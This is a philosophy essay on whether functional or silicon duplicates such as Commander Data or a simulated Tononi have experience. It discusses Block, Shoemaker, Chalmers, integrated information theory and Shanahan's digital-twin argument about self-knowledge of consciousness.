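Block's example is Commander Data, the android from *Star Trek*, whom he imagines as having a brain of silicon chips. Block's version of Data matches people only in the causal relations that common sense recognizes, such as pain making people moan, so he is less similar to a person than a functional duplicate would be. We have a reason to think Data is conscious because he functions like a person, but Block thinks further discoveries could cancel this reason. Suppose the state that plays the role of pain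 in an android turned out to be the same kind of state that regulates the pituitary gland in people, a state nobody feels. The android's moans would then be much weaker evidence of pain.

Block stipulates that there is no such discovery to make about Data, whose chips have nothing relevant in common with human brains. He claims that a difference in hardware is not by itself a rational ground for denying that Data has experience. By a rational ground he means something stronger than a reason and weaker than certainty, but enough for knowledge. He also claims that nobody has any idea what a rational ground for either affirming or denying Data's experience would look like. He offers no argument for this last claim and hopes that readers will find it obvious.

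Physicalism does not seem to settle the question. If all conscious beings must share some deep physical property, Data presumably lacks it. But a physicalist could also say that experience is *either* the human physical state *or* Data's, or that it is the functional organization that people and Data share. Block has no evidence against these two theories, but he doubts that anyone could have good reason to believe them.

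Scientists accept that water is H<sub>2</sub>O because this explains a great deal, such as why ice floats. An either-or theory of experience would not explain things this way. Molten glass hardens without forming the regular lattice that freezing water forms. One could define a single process that covered both, but scientists treat them as two because their explanations differ. The theory that experience is the shared organization could also leave some effects of pain unexplained. It might explain why pain makes people say "ouch," which is part of that organization, but if psychologists discovered that pain also makes sounds seem higher in pitch, the theory would not explain this effect. There is no good reason for the two effects to need different kinds of explanation.

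Experiments on human consciousness may not help. In people, the felt intensity of a stimulus grows as a fixed power of its physical intensity, with a different power for each sense. If Data's reports did not follow this law, that might show that Data had no experience, or only that the law depends on human hardware. One would have to know whether Data was conscious to decide which.

The philosopher Brian McLaughlin objects that physical similarity already counts for more than function in ordinary judgments. People are confident that babies have experience, although babies function very differently from adults, and they would be much less confident about a robot that behaved just like a baby. Block agrees that physical similarity is important evidence but denies that it is the only evidence, because similar behavior could come from similar experiences with different physical bases. McLaughlin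 gives hardware-level theorists a reason for their view, but they would need a further argument to show that experience cannot have more than one basis.

Papineau and Hartry Field suggested to Block that there may be no fact to discover. If people found an alien plant that resembled wood in some ways but not others, they would just have to decide whether to call it "wood". Block replies that even after deciding how to use the word "conscious", people would still wonder whether Data's state felt the same as theirs.

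### Whether one's own case is secure

Block assumes that a person knows they have experience. He sets scepticism aside at the start, and says that the mere possibility of an unconscious duplicate is not a form of scepticism as long as nobody claims that *we* are the duplicate. That is reasonable in a paper about other creatures, but his argument therefore cannot reassure someone who is worried about whether they have experience themselves.

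His argument also gives them no new reason to worry. The doubt about Data arises because the clear examples of experience all come from humans and animals with similar brains, and nobody knows how to extend what scientists learn from these examples to something so different. This is no reason to doubt the examples. If Papineau and Field are right, the claim that humans have experience is even more secure, because human experience sets the standard for applying the word.

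But Data could use the same reasoning, treating silicon experience as the clear example and human experience as the open question. Block imagines Data protesting in court that nobody has told Data how to find out whether humans are conscious. If Data has no experience, Data's clear example is not an example of experience, yet the argument sounds just as good. So the person's starting point must be better than Data's for a reason that is not part of the argument. On a thick account of phenomenal concepts, the reason is that the person's thought contains an experience, but a thin account does not seem to offer any reason.

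The philosopher John Searle told Block that if he were such a device, he would know from his own point of view whether he was conscious. This is plausible if the device is conscious. An unconscious functional duplicate of Searle would have no point of view to consult, but it would still report that it had consulted one and was conscious. Hardware-level theorists cannot remove this difficulty by saying that people have the right kind of brain, because these theorists identified the right kind of brain by assuming that people have experience.

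## Experience as a working part that another part could replace

A person's judgments have the same physical causes as their physical duplicate's, so no physical test could detect experience making a difference between them. But a computer that simulates the person has chips where the person has neurons. If experience is something neurons do, as some hardware-level theories hold, then a pain can help cause the person's judgment "I am in pain" while something else causes the computer's.

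Block (1980), in *Are Absent Qualia Impossible?*, used this idea to answer Shoemaker's argument that if ersatz pain were possible, people could not know that their own pain was genuine. ("Qualia" means the ways experiences feel.) Block did not dispute a causal theory of knowledge, and he agreed that people know how their pains feel. But he denied that the possibility of ersatz pain would make the feeling of a genuine pain irrelevant to its effects.

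### The little man and the hydraulic computer

Block's example of a system that might have ersatz pain is a body that looks like yours but has a hollow space in its head, where a little man works. Nerves from the sense organs switch on lamps in the space, and buttons on a console activate the nerves that move the muscles. On one wall hangs an enormous table that describes you. Suppose the number on the man's blackboard is 1,975, the number of the state you are in, and the lamps show a pattern he has learned to call input 342. He finds the box where row 342 meets column 1,975 and reads the instruction in it, which is to change the number to 7,651 and press a particular pattern of buttons. He does this and then looks at the lamps again.

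If the table is right, the body behaves just as you would in any situation. When you have a headache and call for aspirin, it calls for aspirin too, although the man need not have a headache or even understand English. Block asked why anyone should suppose that the system as a whole has a headache. He did not present this as proof that ersatz pain is possible, because intuitions about such cases are easy to manipulate. He also thought the system seemed to lack thoughts as much as feelings. Even if the system does feel nothing, it doesn't follow that your own headache plays no part in making you call for aspirin.

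Block thought Shoemaker was picturing experience as something like the color of the wires in a computer that nobody can open. The wires may be red, but the computer would work the same way if they were green, so nobody will ever find out their color. Someone who believes in ersatz pain can instead compare experience to the fluid in a hydraulic computer. An electrical computer can do the same job without fluid, but the hydraulic one still needs its fluid to work. Similarly, some mousetraps work without springs, but springs still make a difference in the traps that have them.

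This claim is more modest than the one Shoemaker attacked, since it does not imply that your pain could lose its feeling and still do everything it does now. But it is enough to refute functionalism if the little man's system really feels nothing, because the system would not be in pain despite being in the functional state that functionalists identify with pain.

### A drinks machine with and without water

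To explain what a table like the little man's contains, Block described a machine that sells Coke for ten cents, takes nickels and dimes, and has two states:

| Coin | In state S1 | In state S2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nickel | Gives nothing, goes to S2 | Gives a Coke, goes to S1 |
| Dime | Gives a Coke, stays in S1 | Gives a Coke and a nickel, goes to S1 |

In effect, the customer has no credit in S1 and five cents of credit in S2. The table doesn't specify the machine's parts, so one could build it to run on water. Each nickel releases one cup from a reservoir into a small tank, and each dime releases two. The tank is empty in S1 and holds one cup in S2. When it holds two cups, their weight trips a lever that drops a Coke and empties the tank. If a third cup arrives, it spills into a side channel and releases a nickel. An electrical version could replace the tank with a switch that is off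 in S1 and on in S2, and use motors to drop the Cokes and the change.

Suppose a customer starts in S1 and puts in five coins. Here is what comes out of the water version, the same machine after someone has drained it, and the electrical version:

| Coin | Water version | Drained version | Electrical version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nickel | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Nickel | Coke | Nothing | Coke |
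| Dime | Coke | Nothing | Coke |
| Nickel | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Dime | Coke and a nickel | Nothing | Coke and a nickel |

Draining the water stops the sales, although the customer would not notice until inserting a second coin. But replacing the water, tank and lever with suitable wiring leaves every output unchanged.

The two working versions match only in how they respond to coins. A hard frost would stop the first and a power cut would stop the second. Block similarly noted that two mental states can be functionally identical according to one psychological theory but not according to another. A strict duplicate of a person has to respond as the person would to every input. Ether, for example, puts a person to sleep by acting on their neurons. It does nothing comparable to chips, so a silicon duplicate would need a sensor for ether and a program for passing out.

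### Two readings of "makes no difference"

Shoemaker had argued that nobody could know about a feature of a mental state if its presence or absence made no difference to what the state causes. Block pointed out that "makes no difference" can mean two things:

- On the Strong Reading, this very state could lack the feature and still cause everything it causes now.
- On the Weak Reading, there could be another state that lacks the feature and causes all the same things.

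The water in the drinks machine makes no difference on the Weak Reading, because the switch does the tank's job without water. It does make a difference on the Strong Reading, because the tank cannot do that job without water. The tank's color makes no difference on either reading. Anything that makes no difference on the Strong Reading also makes none on the Weak Reading, but the reverse is not true, as the water example shows.

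Shoemaker's argument has to use the same reading throughout. On the Strong Reading, Block accepts that nobody could know about a feature that makes no difference. But the possibility of ersatz pain shows only that some *other* state could do the work of pain without any feeling. It does not show that a genuine pain could lose its feeling and still do that work, which is what the Strong Reading requires. On the Weak Reading, the possibility of ersatz pain does show that feeling makes no difference, since that is what it means for ersatz pain to be possible. Shoemaker then needs the claim that people cannot know about a feature of their mental states whenever some other state could do the same work without it. Block said that this claim assumes what Shoemaker set out to prove.

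Block also explained why a functionalist might overlook the difference. If pain is just the state that has a certain causal role, then any state with that role is pain, and the two readings are equivalent. But Shoemaker was not entitled to assume functionalism, because he was defending it.

Block seems right about this. A mechanic who opens the drinks machine can know that it contains water, even though a machine without water would have sold the same drinks. But the mechanic sees the water because it reflects light, and Block's table leaves out that effect. The causal role of pain includes all its effects on introspective judgment, so introspection can't check for pain the way the mechanic checks for water.

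### Removing a pain and replacing it

Suppose the pain of a burned hand is a certain activity in a person's neurons. If an anesthetic stops the activity and nothing takes its place, the person stops judging that the hand hurts. If surgeons instead replace the neurons with chips that do the same job, the person will still judge that it hurts, even though the pain may be gone if experience depends on the hardware. In that case, the pain originally helped produce the judgment, but something without pain can do the same job.

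A smoke alarm can help show whether this kind of dependence is enough for knowledge. Smoke sets off the alarm, which would otherwise have stayed silent, but steam could also have set it off. If the alarm is in a hallway that steam never reaches, people who hear it can know that there is smoke. If it is outside a bathroom, they cannot know until they look, even when smoke did set it off. So people can learn from a signal that something else could have produced, as long as that other cause was unlikely.

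Pains stop every day because people heal, fall asleep or take painkillers, and the judgment that one is in pain normally stops too. No surgeon can yet replace the relevant neurons with chips. So in the situations that could easily arise, the judgment starts and stops with the pain, and the pain is one of its causes. This satisfies a causal theory of knowledge. Epiphenomenalism can't satisfy it, because it holds that pain causes nothing.

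But people who hear an alarm can go into the kitchen and look. Someone who wonders whether they have pain or ersatz pain can only introspect again, and chips would produce the same result again. Block's reply does not refute Shoemaker's argument that, if ersatz pain were possible, nobody could infer from a state's effects that it has any feeling. Similarly, a customer who gets a Coke cannot infer that the machine contains water, even if water released the can. Block has shown that a feeling can help cause a judgment, but not how the person making the judgment can tell that a feeling caused it.

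Michael Tye argued that ersatz states are incoherent, relying on the principle that two functionally equivalent systems remain equivalent if they exchange corresponding states. The drinks machines suggest that this principle needs qualification. If a mechanic swapped the switch and the tank, neither machine would sell anything, because a switch cannot hold water and a tank cannot complete a circuit. What a part does depends on the parts around it, and Robert Van Gulick criticized Tye's argument on similar grounds. In *Vindicating the Absent Qualia Objection*, Conee (2017) thinks that Van Gulick's criticism does not refute the argument, but still defends the objection to functionalism that Tye was attacking.

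### Which features of the hardware matter

Water trips the lever in the drinks machine by its weight. It is also clear and safe to drink, but those features do nothing in the machine. A sceptic can therefore grant that an activity in the neurons causes the judgment "I am in pain" and still ask whether the way the activity feels helps to cause the judgment, or is like the clearness of the water. If one could remove the feeling without changing the rest of the activity, the judgment would still occur, so the feeling would make no difference even on the Strong Reading.

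Hardware-level theorists can avoid this result if they identify the feeling with features of the neurons that produce a person's judgment that they feel pain, so that nobody could remove one without the other. They have to say more than that experience depends on something physical. A biological naturalist who thinks that experience requires metabolism, for example, has to say what metabolism contributes to the judgment. If metabolism only supplies the neurons with energy, a battery could do that for chips, and it would be unclear why a person's confidence that they feel pain has anything to do with metabolism.

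In *Curse of the qualia* (1986), the philosopher Stephen White raised a related problem for physicalists who think that a functional duplicate of a person could lack feeling, but that a duplicate in every objective respect would have to feel the same as the person. Most hardware-level theorists hold roughly this view. White argued that these physicalists have no principled way to say which properties of the brain matter to how a state feels.

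The natural answer is that the properties a part uses to perform its function matter, but it is hard to say which replacements this allows. Sand has weight too, so a machine that ran on sand could trip the same lever. If sand can replace water because it performs the same function, then electric current seems to qualify as well, which leads back to functionalism. A theorist who excludes current needs a reason beyond function. They can point out that sand and water both use weight and current does not. This is a real difference in mechanism, and it fits Block's suggestion on Mindscape that neurons built around different ions might support experience if they worked in a similar way. But pointing to a difference in mechanism doesn't explain why there should be a difference in feeling, and the outputs can't be used to decide, since they are the same in every case.

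White also argued that these physicalists face an old difficulty about property dualism, the view that some properties of the brain are not physical. People in pain do not recognize their state as activity in neurons but seem to recognize it by how it feels, and the feeling then looks like an additional property that the physical description has left out. Functionalists hoped to avoid this by saying that people pick out pain by its causal role, but someone who thinks the feeling goes beyond the role cannot say this. White concluded that the only alternative to functionalism was a view on which even creatures alike in every objective respect could differ in what they feel, and he did not expect functionalism's critics to like it. Four years later, Loar proposed that people recognize an experience by the experience itself, which gives hardware-level theorists a possible reply, though they would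 still have to say which properties matter.

A functionalist can also include hardware in the definition of a mental state's role. According to Block's *Qualia* (1995), William Lycan did this by including details of human physiology and the biological purposes of states, so that a country's economy could not have experiences just by being organized like a brain. On such a view, a silicon simulation would not be a functional duplicate either. Block objected that the definitions would exclude other creatures that have minds, and that this was "functionalism in name only" because functionalism defines mental states independently of hardware.

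### Shoemaker's reply

In 1975, Shoemaker had already given a reason to expect ersatz pain and real pain to have different effects. When someone says that they feel a sharp pain, this is good evidence that they have some feeling, because feelings normally cause people to say such things. He thought this strongly suggested that if one person's state has a feeling and another person's otherwise similar state does not, the two states will influence behavior differently. The drinks machine shows that they need not, because water normally causes the sales in one version, but the version without water makes the same sales.

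Shoemaker replied to Block in *Absent Qualia Are Impossible* (1981) and kept his original conclusion. He thought the issue mattered far beyond his own argument, because functionalism fails as a general philosophy of mind if a state with no feeling could be functionally equivalent to one that necessarily has a feeling. The paper also contains a distinction that can be used against Block, similar to the one Macpherson later drew between limited and unlimited zombies. A state that causes only an imitation of the judgment "I am in pain" does not do everything a pain does.

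Shoemaker's later account of introspection makes this reply more definite. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, pain and the belief that one is in pain have to be defined together. Someone is in pain only if they are in a state that tends to cause that belief, at least in creatures that have the necessary concepts and are considering the question. Someone has the belief only if the pain itself directly causes it. Suppose surgeons have replaced a person's neurons with chips, and the person says that the burn still hurts. If the person believes this, then pain caused the belief, so the chips have produced pain. If there is no pain, the person does not have the belief, so the chips have not done everything the neurons did, as ersatz pain would require.

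This would protect functionalism against Block, but it wouldn't much help someone unsure whether they have experience. They would have to know whether they have the belief or only a state that resembles it, and the same words would come to mind either way. A hardware-level theorist can also accept the second description of the surgery and say that the chips have failed to produce the belief, though nobody can detect the failure.

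The philosopher George Bealer objects that Shoemaker's definitions are circular, because they define the belief that one is in pain by the pain that produces it, and define pain partly by its tendency to produce that belief. One way to avoid the circle would be to say that the belief is about the physical state that fills the role, not about the role. Functionalists do not want this, and some of them, including Shoemaker, have proposed other solutions. A hardware-level theorist would welcome the first solution, because it implies that a person who believes they are in pain has a belief about their neurons, whether or not they know it.

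### Whether the role or the realizer explains the judgment

Even if a pain helps to cause the judgment, the causal role might explain the judgment better. One could explain why the machine dropped a Coke after the second nickel by saying that it already held five cents of credit, which is true of both working versions, or that the tank had filled up, which is true of only one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stephen Yablo suggested that a cause should be commensurate with its effect. If a driver stops at a scarlet light, the light's being red explains this better than its being scarlet, because the driver would have stopped for any shade of red.

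The same reasoning is awkward for hardware-level theorists. The person would have judged "I am in pain" whether neurons or chips had played the role, so the role seems commensurate with the judgment, while the neurons are like the particular shade. If the experience belongs to the neurons, citing it gives more detail than is needed to explain why the person thinks they have it.

There is also an argument for the realizer. Laws about neurons may be enough to explain everything a person in pain does, in which case the role seems to add nothing. Philosophers call this the causal exclusion problem. *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?* (Block 2003) defines a role property as the property of having some other property that has certain effects. In the drinks machine, the weight of the water moves the lever, and the fact that the machine has *something* that moves the lever adds no further force.

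The role is an especially poor explanation of the judgment that one is in pain. If pain is defined as whatever state makes people wince, saying that someone winced because they were in pain is not very informative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the reply that pain also has effects outside its definition. Psychologists might discover, for example, that pain makes people more resilient. But Shoemaker made the judgment that one is in pain part of the role. On his definition, saying that someone made this judgment because they were in pain comes close to saying that they made it because they were in a state that makes people judge this. A description of what their neurons were doing would be more informative.

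The role and the realizer may both be causes of the same effect. Some philosophers hold that, roughly, one thing causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. By that test, the credit and the water both helped to cause the sale. Shoemaker and Jessica Wilson have proposed that the powers of a mental property are among the powers of the physical property that realizes it. On this proposal, a cup of water in the tank has all the powers that go with being in S2, and others, such as the power to rust the tank.

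These proposals let a hardware-level theorist count experience as a cause of the judgment. They do not make experience the better explanation, because the water and the switch share the power to drop a Coke for a nickel. To go further, the theorist can deny that the person and the duplicate make the same judgment. If a pain is literally part of the judgment that one is in pain, as Macpherson and Chalmers think, then chips that produced no pain could not have produced that judgment. Unlike the particular shade of red, the pain could not then have been replaced by something else with the same effect.

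Block may not be able to use this reply. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book about Block's work, Pautz and Stoljar explain that he takes experience to depend on biology but intelligence to depend on computation, and that he explains what beliefs represent partly by their functional role. He therefore thinks that Commander Data, the silicon android, has beliefs and desires even if it has no experiences. If the belief that one is in pain is like other beliefs, Data can have the same belief as a person with a burned hand, and Data's belief can be fully explained without any pain. Block would have to make an exception for beliefs about experience or accept that their functional role explains why people hold them at least as well as the experience does.

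## The digital twin who insists that he is conscious

Block did not settle which physical features of a brain matter for experience. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory gives an unusually exact answer. It also implies that a computer simulating Tononi's brain could defend his theory and insist that it was conscious while experiencing almost nothing. Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, used this case to ask how Tononi could know that he is not the computer.

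### What Φ measures

The present state of a physical system limits what its state could have been a moment ago and what it could be a moment from now. Φ measures how much the system as a whole limits these past and future states, beyond what its parts do separately. To calculate Φ, one divides the system where a cut makes the least difference and measures how much of the causal structure the cut destroys.

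Suppose two switches each take the position that the other had a moment earlier. If someone cuts either connection, one switch stops depending on the other, so the pair has some Φ. If each switch only repeats its own last position, separating them changes nothing, so Φ is zero. Φ is also zero if the first switch sets the second but the second doesn't affect the first, because blocking influence from the second to the first would then change nothing.

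Feedback raises Φ because it lets a network affect itself. Tononi and Koch explain in *Consciousness* (2014) that a network whose signals only run forward takes its input from outside and sends its output elsewhere, so as a whole it has no effect on itself. Its Φ is zero, however useful its output. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks of six on-off units. The one with mostly forward connections has a Φ of 0.48 ibits, the theory's unit of information, and the one with rich feedback has 11,452 ibits.

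Tononi and Koch think this explains some facts about the brain. The cerebellum contains 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, but people who lose nearly all of it don't complain of being less conscious. The cerebellum consists of small modules that work largely independently, whereas the specialized parts of the cerebral cortex interact quickly and strongly with one another.

Each transistor in a computer responds to only a few others, so Tononi and Koch suspect that a computer would break up into many tiny systems with low Φ, whatever program it was running. They argue that even if it simulated every neuron and synapse of a human brain, it would "experience next to nothing." They compare this to simulating a giant star on a computer, which does not bend space-time around the machine.

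The comparison with a star doesn't by itself show that a simulation lacks experience. Kanai and Ma point out that someone who denies that a simulation has experience must identify the structure it lacks. Integrated information theory identifies such a structure, and in very small cases we can calculate whether a computer has it.

*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) compares a system of four logic gates, PQRS, with a simple 117-gate stored-program computer that simulates it exactly. Chandaria and colleagues report that PQRS has a Φ of 391.25 ibits and the computer has less than 6. According to *Only what exists can cause* (2022), which applies the theory to free will, the computer as a whole is not integrated. Only parts of it are, such as the memory registers and the clock, and their causal structure would be the same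 whatever system the computer was simulating.

Findlay and colleagues call PQRS and the computer fully functionally equivalent, but Chandaria and colleagues think the two match only in their outputs and use different algorithms. If so, the computer is just a behavioral duplicate of PQRS, and many functionalists could accept that the two differ in experience. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) describes three small systems that match more closely. They count coins, as Block's drinks machine did, and go through equivalent sequences of overall states, but their causal structures differ. The theory therefore allows differences in experience even between systems that move from state to state in the same way.

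### Replacing neurons one at a time

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), Chalmers argued that a functional duplicate under the actual laws of nature would have experience. He imagined surgeons replacing a person's neurons one by one with chips that respond to their neighbors exactly as the neurons did. The person's behavior never changes. If the brain has no experience once it is all silicon, experience must have either vanished suddenly or faded during the replacement.

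If experience vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron would remove every color and sound, even though replacing millions of others had not. Chalmers thought this would require a strange jump in the laws that connect brains with experience.

To show what is wrong with the idea that experience would fade, Chalmers described a man named Joe, who is halfway through the process. Joe is at a basketball game where his original self would have seen bright red and yellow uniforms, but he experiences only a pale pink. Because his brain is still organized in the same way, he says and judges that the colors are bright. He is paying attention and nothing has impaired his reasoning, yet he is wrong about almost everything he experiences. Chalmers found this so implausible that he concluded experience would persist.

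Joe is a harder case than a zombie for people who rely on acquaintance, because he does have experience. They might reply that Joe's thought "I am having this" is true when he attends to the pale pink, and that his mistake is to call the color bright or think it looks as it did last week. But then acquaintance would not help him notice that most of his experience had gone.

People sometimes lose experience without noticing. *Integrated Information Theory* (Tononi and Boly, 2025) describes patients with extensive damage to the visual cortex for whom half of space "ceases to exist," and who typically do not realize that anything is wrong. This makes Joe's mistake less strange. But damage to these patients' brains may explain why they don't notice their loss, and a doctor can discover it by testing their vision, whereas Joe would pass every test.

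In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), John Searle had considered a case in which the person does notice. As the chips go in, the person finds their experience shrinking. The doctors hold up a red object and ask what the person sees. The person wants to cry out that they are going blind, but hears their own voice say, without their control, that they see a red object.

Searle's version cannot happen to an exact functional duplicate, although it is attractive because the person still knows the truth about their own experience. The thought "I am going blind" would normally have effects, such as panic or an attempt to stop the operation. But each chip does what the neuron it replaced would have done, and the remaining neurons receive the same signals as before, so nothing in the brain behaves differently. The horrified thought would have to occur without any change in the activity that produces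 the person's judgments.

A hardware-level theorist can say that the person's judgments do change, because experience was part of them. But this would not give Searle the judgment he wants, which is "I am going blind." The judgment "I see red" might lose its content as the experience disappeared, but nothing would turn it into a judgment about blindness.

Under integrated information theory, some chips might preserve experience. Tononi and Koch allow that neuromorphic hardware, whose physical circuits are arranged like a brain's, might one day approach our level of consciousness. Such chips could preserve the feedback between neurons, so Shanahan changes the operation to test the theory. Tiny robots in the brain send each neuron's input signals to an outside computer, which simulates the neuron and returns its output. Once two connected neurons are both simulated, the connection between them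 also becomes part of the program. In the end, no physical feedback between neurons is left.

Shanahan infers that Φ would decline gradually and that Tononi and Koch must accept fading. I'm less sure, because they predict a sudden change in a similar case. They think that if someone slowly weakened the fibers connecting the two halves of the brain, a tiny further change would at some point split a single experience into two. Among overlapping systems, only the one with the highest Φ has experience, and a small physical change can determine which one that is. The theory might therefore also predict and explain jumps during Shanahan's operation. The person would not notice a jump, just as Joe does not notice the fading.

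### Tononi and his twin

Shanahan supposes that the patient is Tononi and that nobody tells him about the operation. Twin Tononi, as Shanahan calls the result, behaves exactly as Tononi would have, so he continues to defend integrated information theory, reject functionalism and insist that he is conscious.

Someone then shows the twin a brain scan, which reveals that his neurons are inactive and that a computer produces everything he says and does. He can refuse to believe the scan, admit that he is not conscious, or give up his view that a simulated brain would lack experience.

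Shanahan sets aside the refusal, because the scan is accurate and refusing to be persuaded by any evidence would not be to the twin's credit. The twin also seems very unlikely to admit that he has no experience. Tononi and Koch wrote that their own consciousness was "the one fact I am absolutely certain of," and whatever led Tononi to write this has a counterpart in the twin. So the twin will give up his objection to functionalism. If the real Tononi wants to keep the theory, he has to say that his twin should have admitted to having no experience.

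Before the scan, one could ask either man, "How do you know you are not a digital simulation?" Shanahan expects Tononi to answer that he is conscious and that, according to his theory, no simulation is. The twin would say the same. If the theory is true, this is a good argument for anyone who already knows that they are conscious. But the theory does not explain how Tononi knows that he is conscious, and if asked how he knows, the twin will again give whatever answer Tononi gives.

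Shanahan next imagines that the operation is reversible. Someone turns Tononi into the twin, tortures the twin, adjusts the original neurons to match whatever the simulated ones learned, and switches the originals back on. According to the theory, the twin felt almost nothing. But the restored Tononi will remember agony and complain about it. If he learns what happened, he might say that his memories are false but still horrible to have. Shanahan offers him $10,000 to go through it again, this time with the memories wiped before the original neurons are switched back on. Shanahan suspects that no defender of the theory would accept.

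A refusal would not show that they secretly disbelieve the theory, because someone 99% confident in it would still be accepting a 1% chance of real torture and could reasonably want more than $10,000 for that. The memories seem more important to me. The restored Tononi has a living brain with high Φ, so according to his theory he is fully conscious. Yet he cannot tell from memory whether he felt anything an hour ago. Even if starting from experience lets him know that he is conscious now, it does not let him know whether he was conscious then.

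### Whether Φ plays any part in the claim

Shanahan's main objection is that Tononi has no more right than his twin to claim to know that he is conscious. Shanahan assumes that someone can legitimately claim this only if their consciousness helps cause the claim. According to the theory, Tononi is conscious because his brain has high Φ, so his high Φ should help cause his claim. But Tononi has not measured his Φ. He and his twin make the same claim through matching chains of causes, and Shanahan thinks neither Tononi's high Φ nor the twin's low Φ plays any part in them.

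He contrasts them with a system that can calculate the Φ of anything, including itself. If the system is made of neurons and has high Φ, it will find this out and, assuming the theory is true, can correctly report that it is conscious. If someone replaces its neurons with digital parts that do the same calculations, the new system will find that its Φ is low and report that it is not conscious. Both versions use the same method, but they get different answers because the method takes their physical structure into account. People don't use a method like this when they judge that they are in pain.

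The contrast is clear, but it sets too high a standard for self-knowledge. Someone who touches a stove can know that it is hot without knowing anything about the motion of its molecules, even if its heat consists in that motion. Likewise, if an experience is an integrated causal structure, it could cause a judgment without the person learning anything about Φ.

The twin also doesn't show that Φ plays no role in what people say about their experience. Researchers estimate how integrated a person's brain activity is by sending a magnetic pulse into the cortex and measuring how complex the electrical response is. Tononi and Boly report that the response is always complex when people are conscious, including in vivid dreams under the anesthetic ketamine, and simple in dreamless sleep. So what people say about having been conscious normally varies with this rough measure of integration. The twin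 shows that something else could produce the same words, just as something else could do the job of the fluid in Block's hydraulic computer.

But one can restate Shanahan's charge. A person's judgment depends on the signals that their neurons send, and Φ depends on more than those signals. Tononi and Koch hold that a silent neuron contributes to experience if it could have fired, but contributes nothing if a drug has made it unable to fire. Suppose a drug disables some neurons in the visual cortex for one second, during which they would have stayed silent anyway. According to the theory, the person's experience changes. But every neuron does what it would have done without the drug, so the person makes the same judgments about what they see.

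This version of the problem doesn't require a computer. If the theory is true, a person with an ordinary living brain could have a change in experience without any change in what they think about it, at least for a moment. Hardware-level theorists who say that people know their experiences because they have the right kind of brain cannot explain this case by appealing to the difference between silicon and a brain.

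Tononi and Boly think that experiments can test whether connections affect experience independently of activity. In one experiment, researchers repeatedly flashed two nearby spots together to strengthen the connections between the parts of the cortex that respond to them. Afterward, people saw the space between two other, more distant spots as contracted, although the activity those spots triggered had presumably not changed. This supports the claim that connections matter, but people could report the contraction only if the new connections had changed some of the activity that led to their reports. An experiment of this kind therefore could not detect a change in experience that left all activity unchanged.

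### Starting from experience

Defenders of the theory have a more basic answer to Shanahan, which is that nobody has to infer that they are conscious. Tononi and Boly begin with experience, whose existence they consider immediate and irrefutable. They identify five features that they think every experience has, such as being a unified whole, and ask what a physical system would have to be like to account for them. They introduce Φ at the end of this reasoning. Tononi does not infer from his brain's structure, or from hearing himself say so, that he is conscious.

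*What we are is more than what we do* (2021) criticizes scientists for mostly studying substitutes for experience, such as reports and functions. In its example, a person keeps their eyes on a dot, and an artificial system does the same by keeping a camera pointed at it. But the person also experiences the dot as located in an extended space, and there need not be anything inside the artificial system that accounts for such an experience.

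Starting from experience answers Shanahan's demand for access to Φ. If people know about experience first and build the theory afterward, they could know they were conscious before anyone had heard of Φ. But the twin would also say that he starts from experience. He would list the same five features, check each by introspection and call them irrefutable. The approach therefore has the same strengths and limits as the appeal to acquaintance.

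The theory can also explain what the judgment is. Tononi and Boly hold that conscious thoughts are parts of an experience, just as colors and sounds are. On this view, Tononi's conscious thought "I have experience" could not occur in a system without experience, so his twin makes only something like Macpherson's pseudo-judgment.

The account also includes an anatomical claim that could turn out to be wrong. Tononi and Boly think experience probably depends mainly on areas toward the back of the cortex. They assign reasoning and reflection largely to circuits that involve the front of the brain, which influence experience without being part of it. So if a person reflects and concludes that they are conscious, much of the reasoning may happen outside the system that has the experience. The theory still requires the conscious thought to be inside that system. If that thought only resulted from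 the reflection and didn't influence what the person then said, Shanahan's charge would apply again to the spoken claim.

### What counts as a cause

Defenders of the theory answer the charge about causes by rejecting Shanahan's description of the two chains as matching. They hold that only what exists can cause anything, and that only integrated systems fully exist, because only they exist for themselves. According to *Only what exists can cause*, when a person's brain supports an experience, the experience is what really exists, and the neurons do not exist in addition to it.

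Suppose a woman decides to ask a question and raises her hand. On this view, her decision, which is part of her experience, causes the movement. If a burst of activity in her spinal cord lifts her hand during dreamless sleep, the movement has no single cause of this kind, only a great many tiny ones. The same is true of what a computer does. When Tononi says that he is conscious, his experience causes him to say it. When his digital twin says it, separate bits of hardware change one another, which the essay calls "dust causing dust."

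If this is right, the theory does not make experience epiphenomenal, and Tononi's claim has a cause that his twin's lacks. But this requires a surprising view of what exists. On that view, a rock that rolls down a hill and crushes an empty car does not strictly cause the damage either, because neither the rock nor the car exists for itself.

The answer also relies on a distinction between causing and predicting. Suppose two identical rows of dominoes start to fall at the same moment. A falling domino in one row lets us predict the next fall in both rows, but it causes only the next fall in its own row. Defenders of the theory grant that one could predict everything a brain will do from the inputs to each neuron, without working out which integrated structures exist. So one could predict every word that Tononi says about his experience without asking whether he is conscious.

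I think this leaves the original worry mostly in place. Shoemaker and Shanahan wanted experience to help cause the judgment because they thought that otherwise the judgment would be the same whether or not it was true. The theory counts experience as the cause, but the computer still produces the same words without experience.

### Whether the twin's words count against the theory

Tononi's perfect copy claims to be conscious and abandons the theory because the computer reproduces what Tononi's neurons would have done. Tononi and a functionalist both expect the copy to say this. If both theories predict these words with certainty, hearing them gives us no reason to prefer either theory. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) similarly argues that more sophisticated AI will not resolve the dispute, which depends on how well each theory explains human consciousness.

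But Tononi and Boly write that the evidence for the theory must ultimately come from adults who can report their experiences. They can consistently trust these reports and distrust the twin's. If the theory is true, people's brains normally lose integration when they stop having experience, so their reports can be good evidence even though a computer's are not. However, a simulated volunteer would have given all the same reports in support of the theory, which is related to what critics call the unfolding argument. The theory's success therefore cannot be what first assures Tononi that his own reports are true, because he had to trust reports like his to test it.

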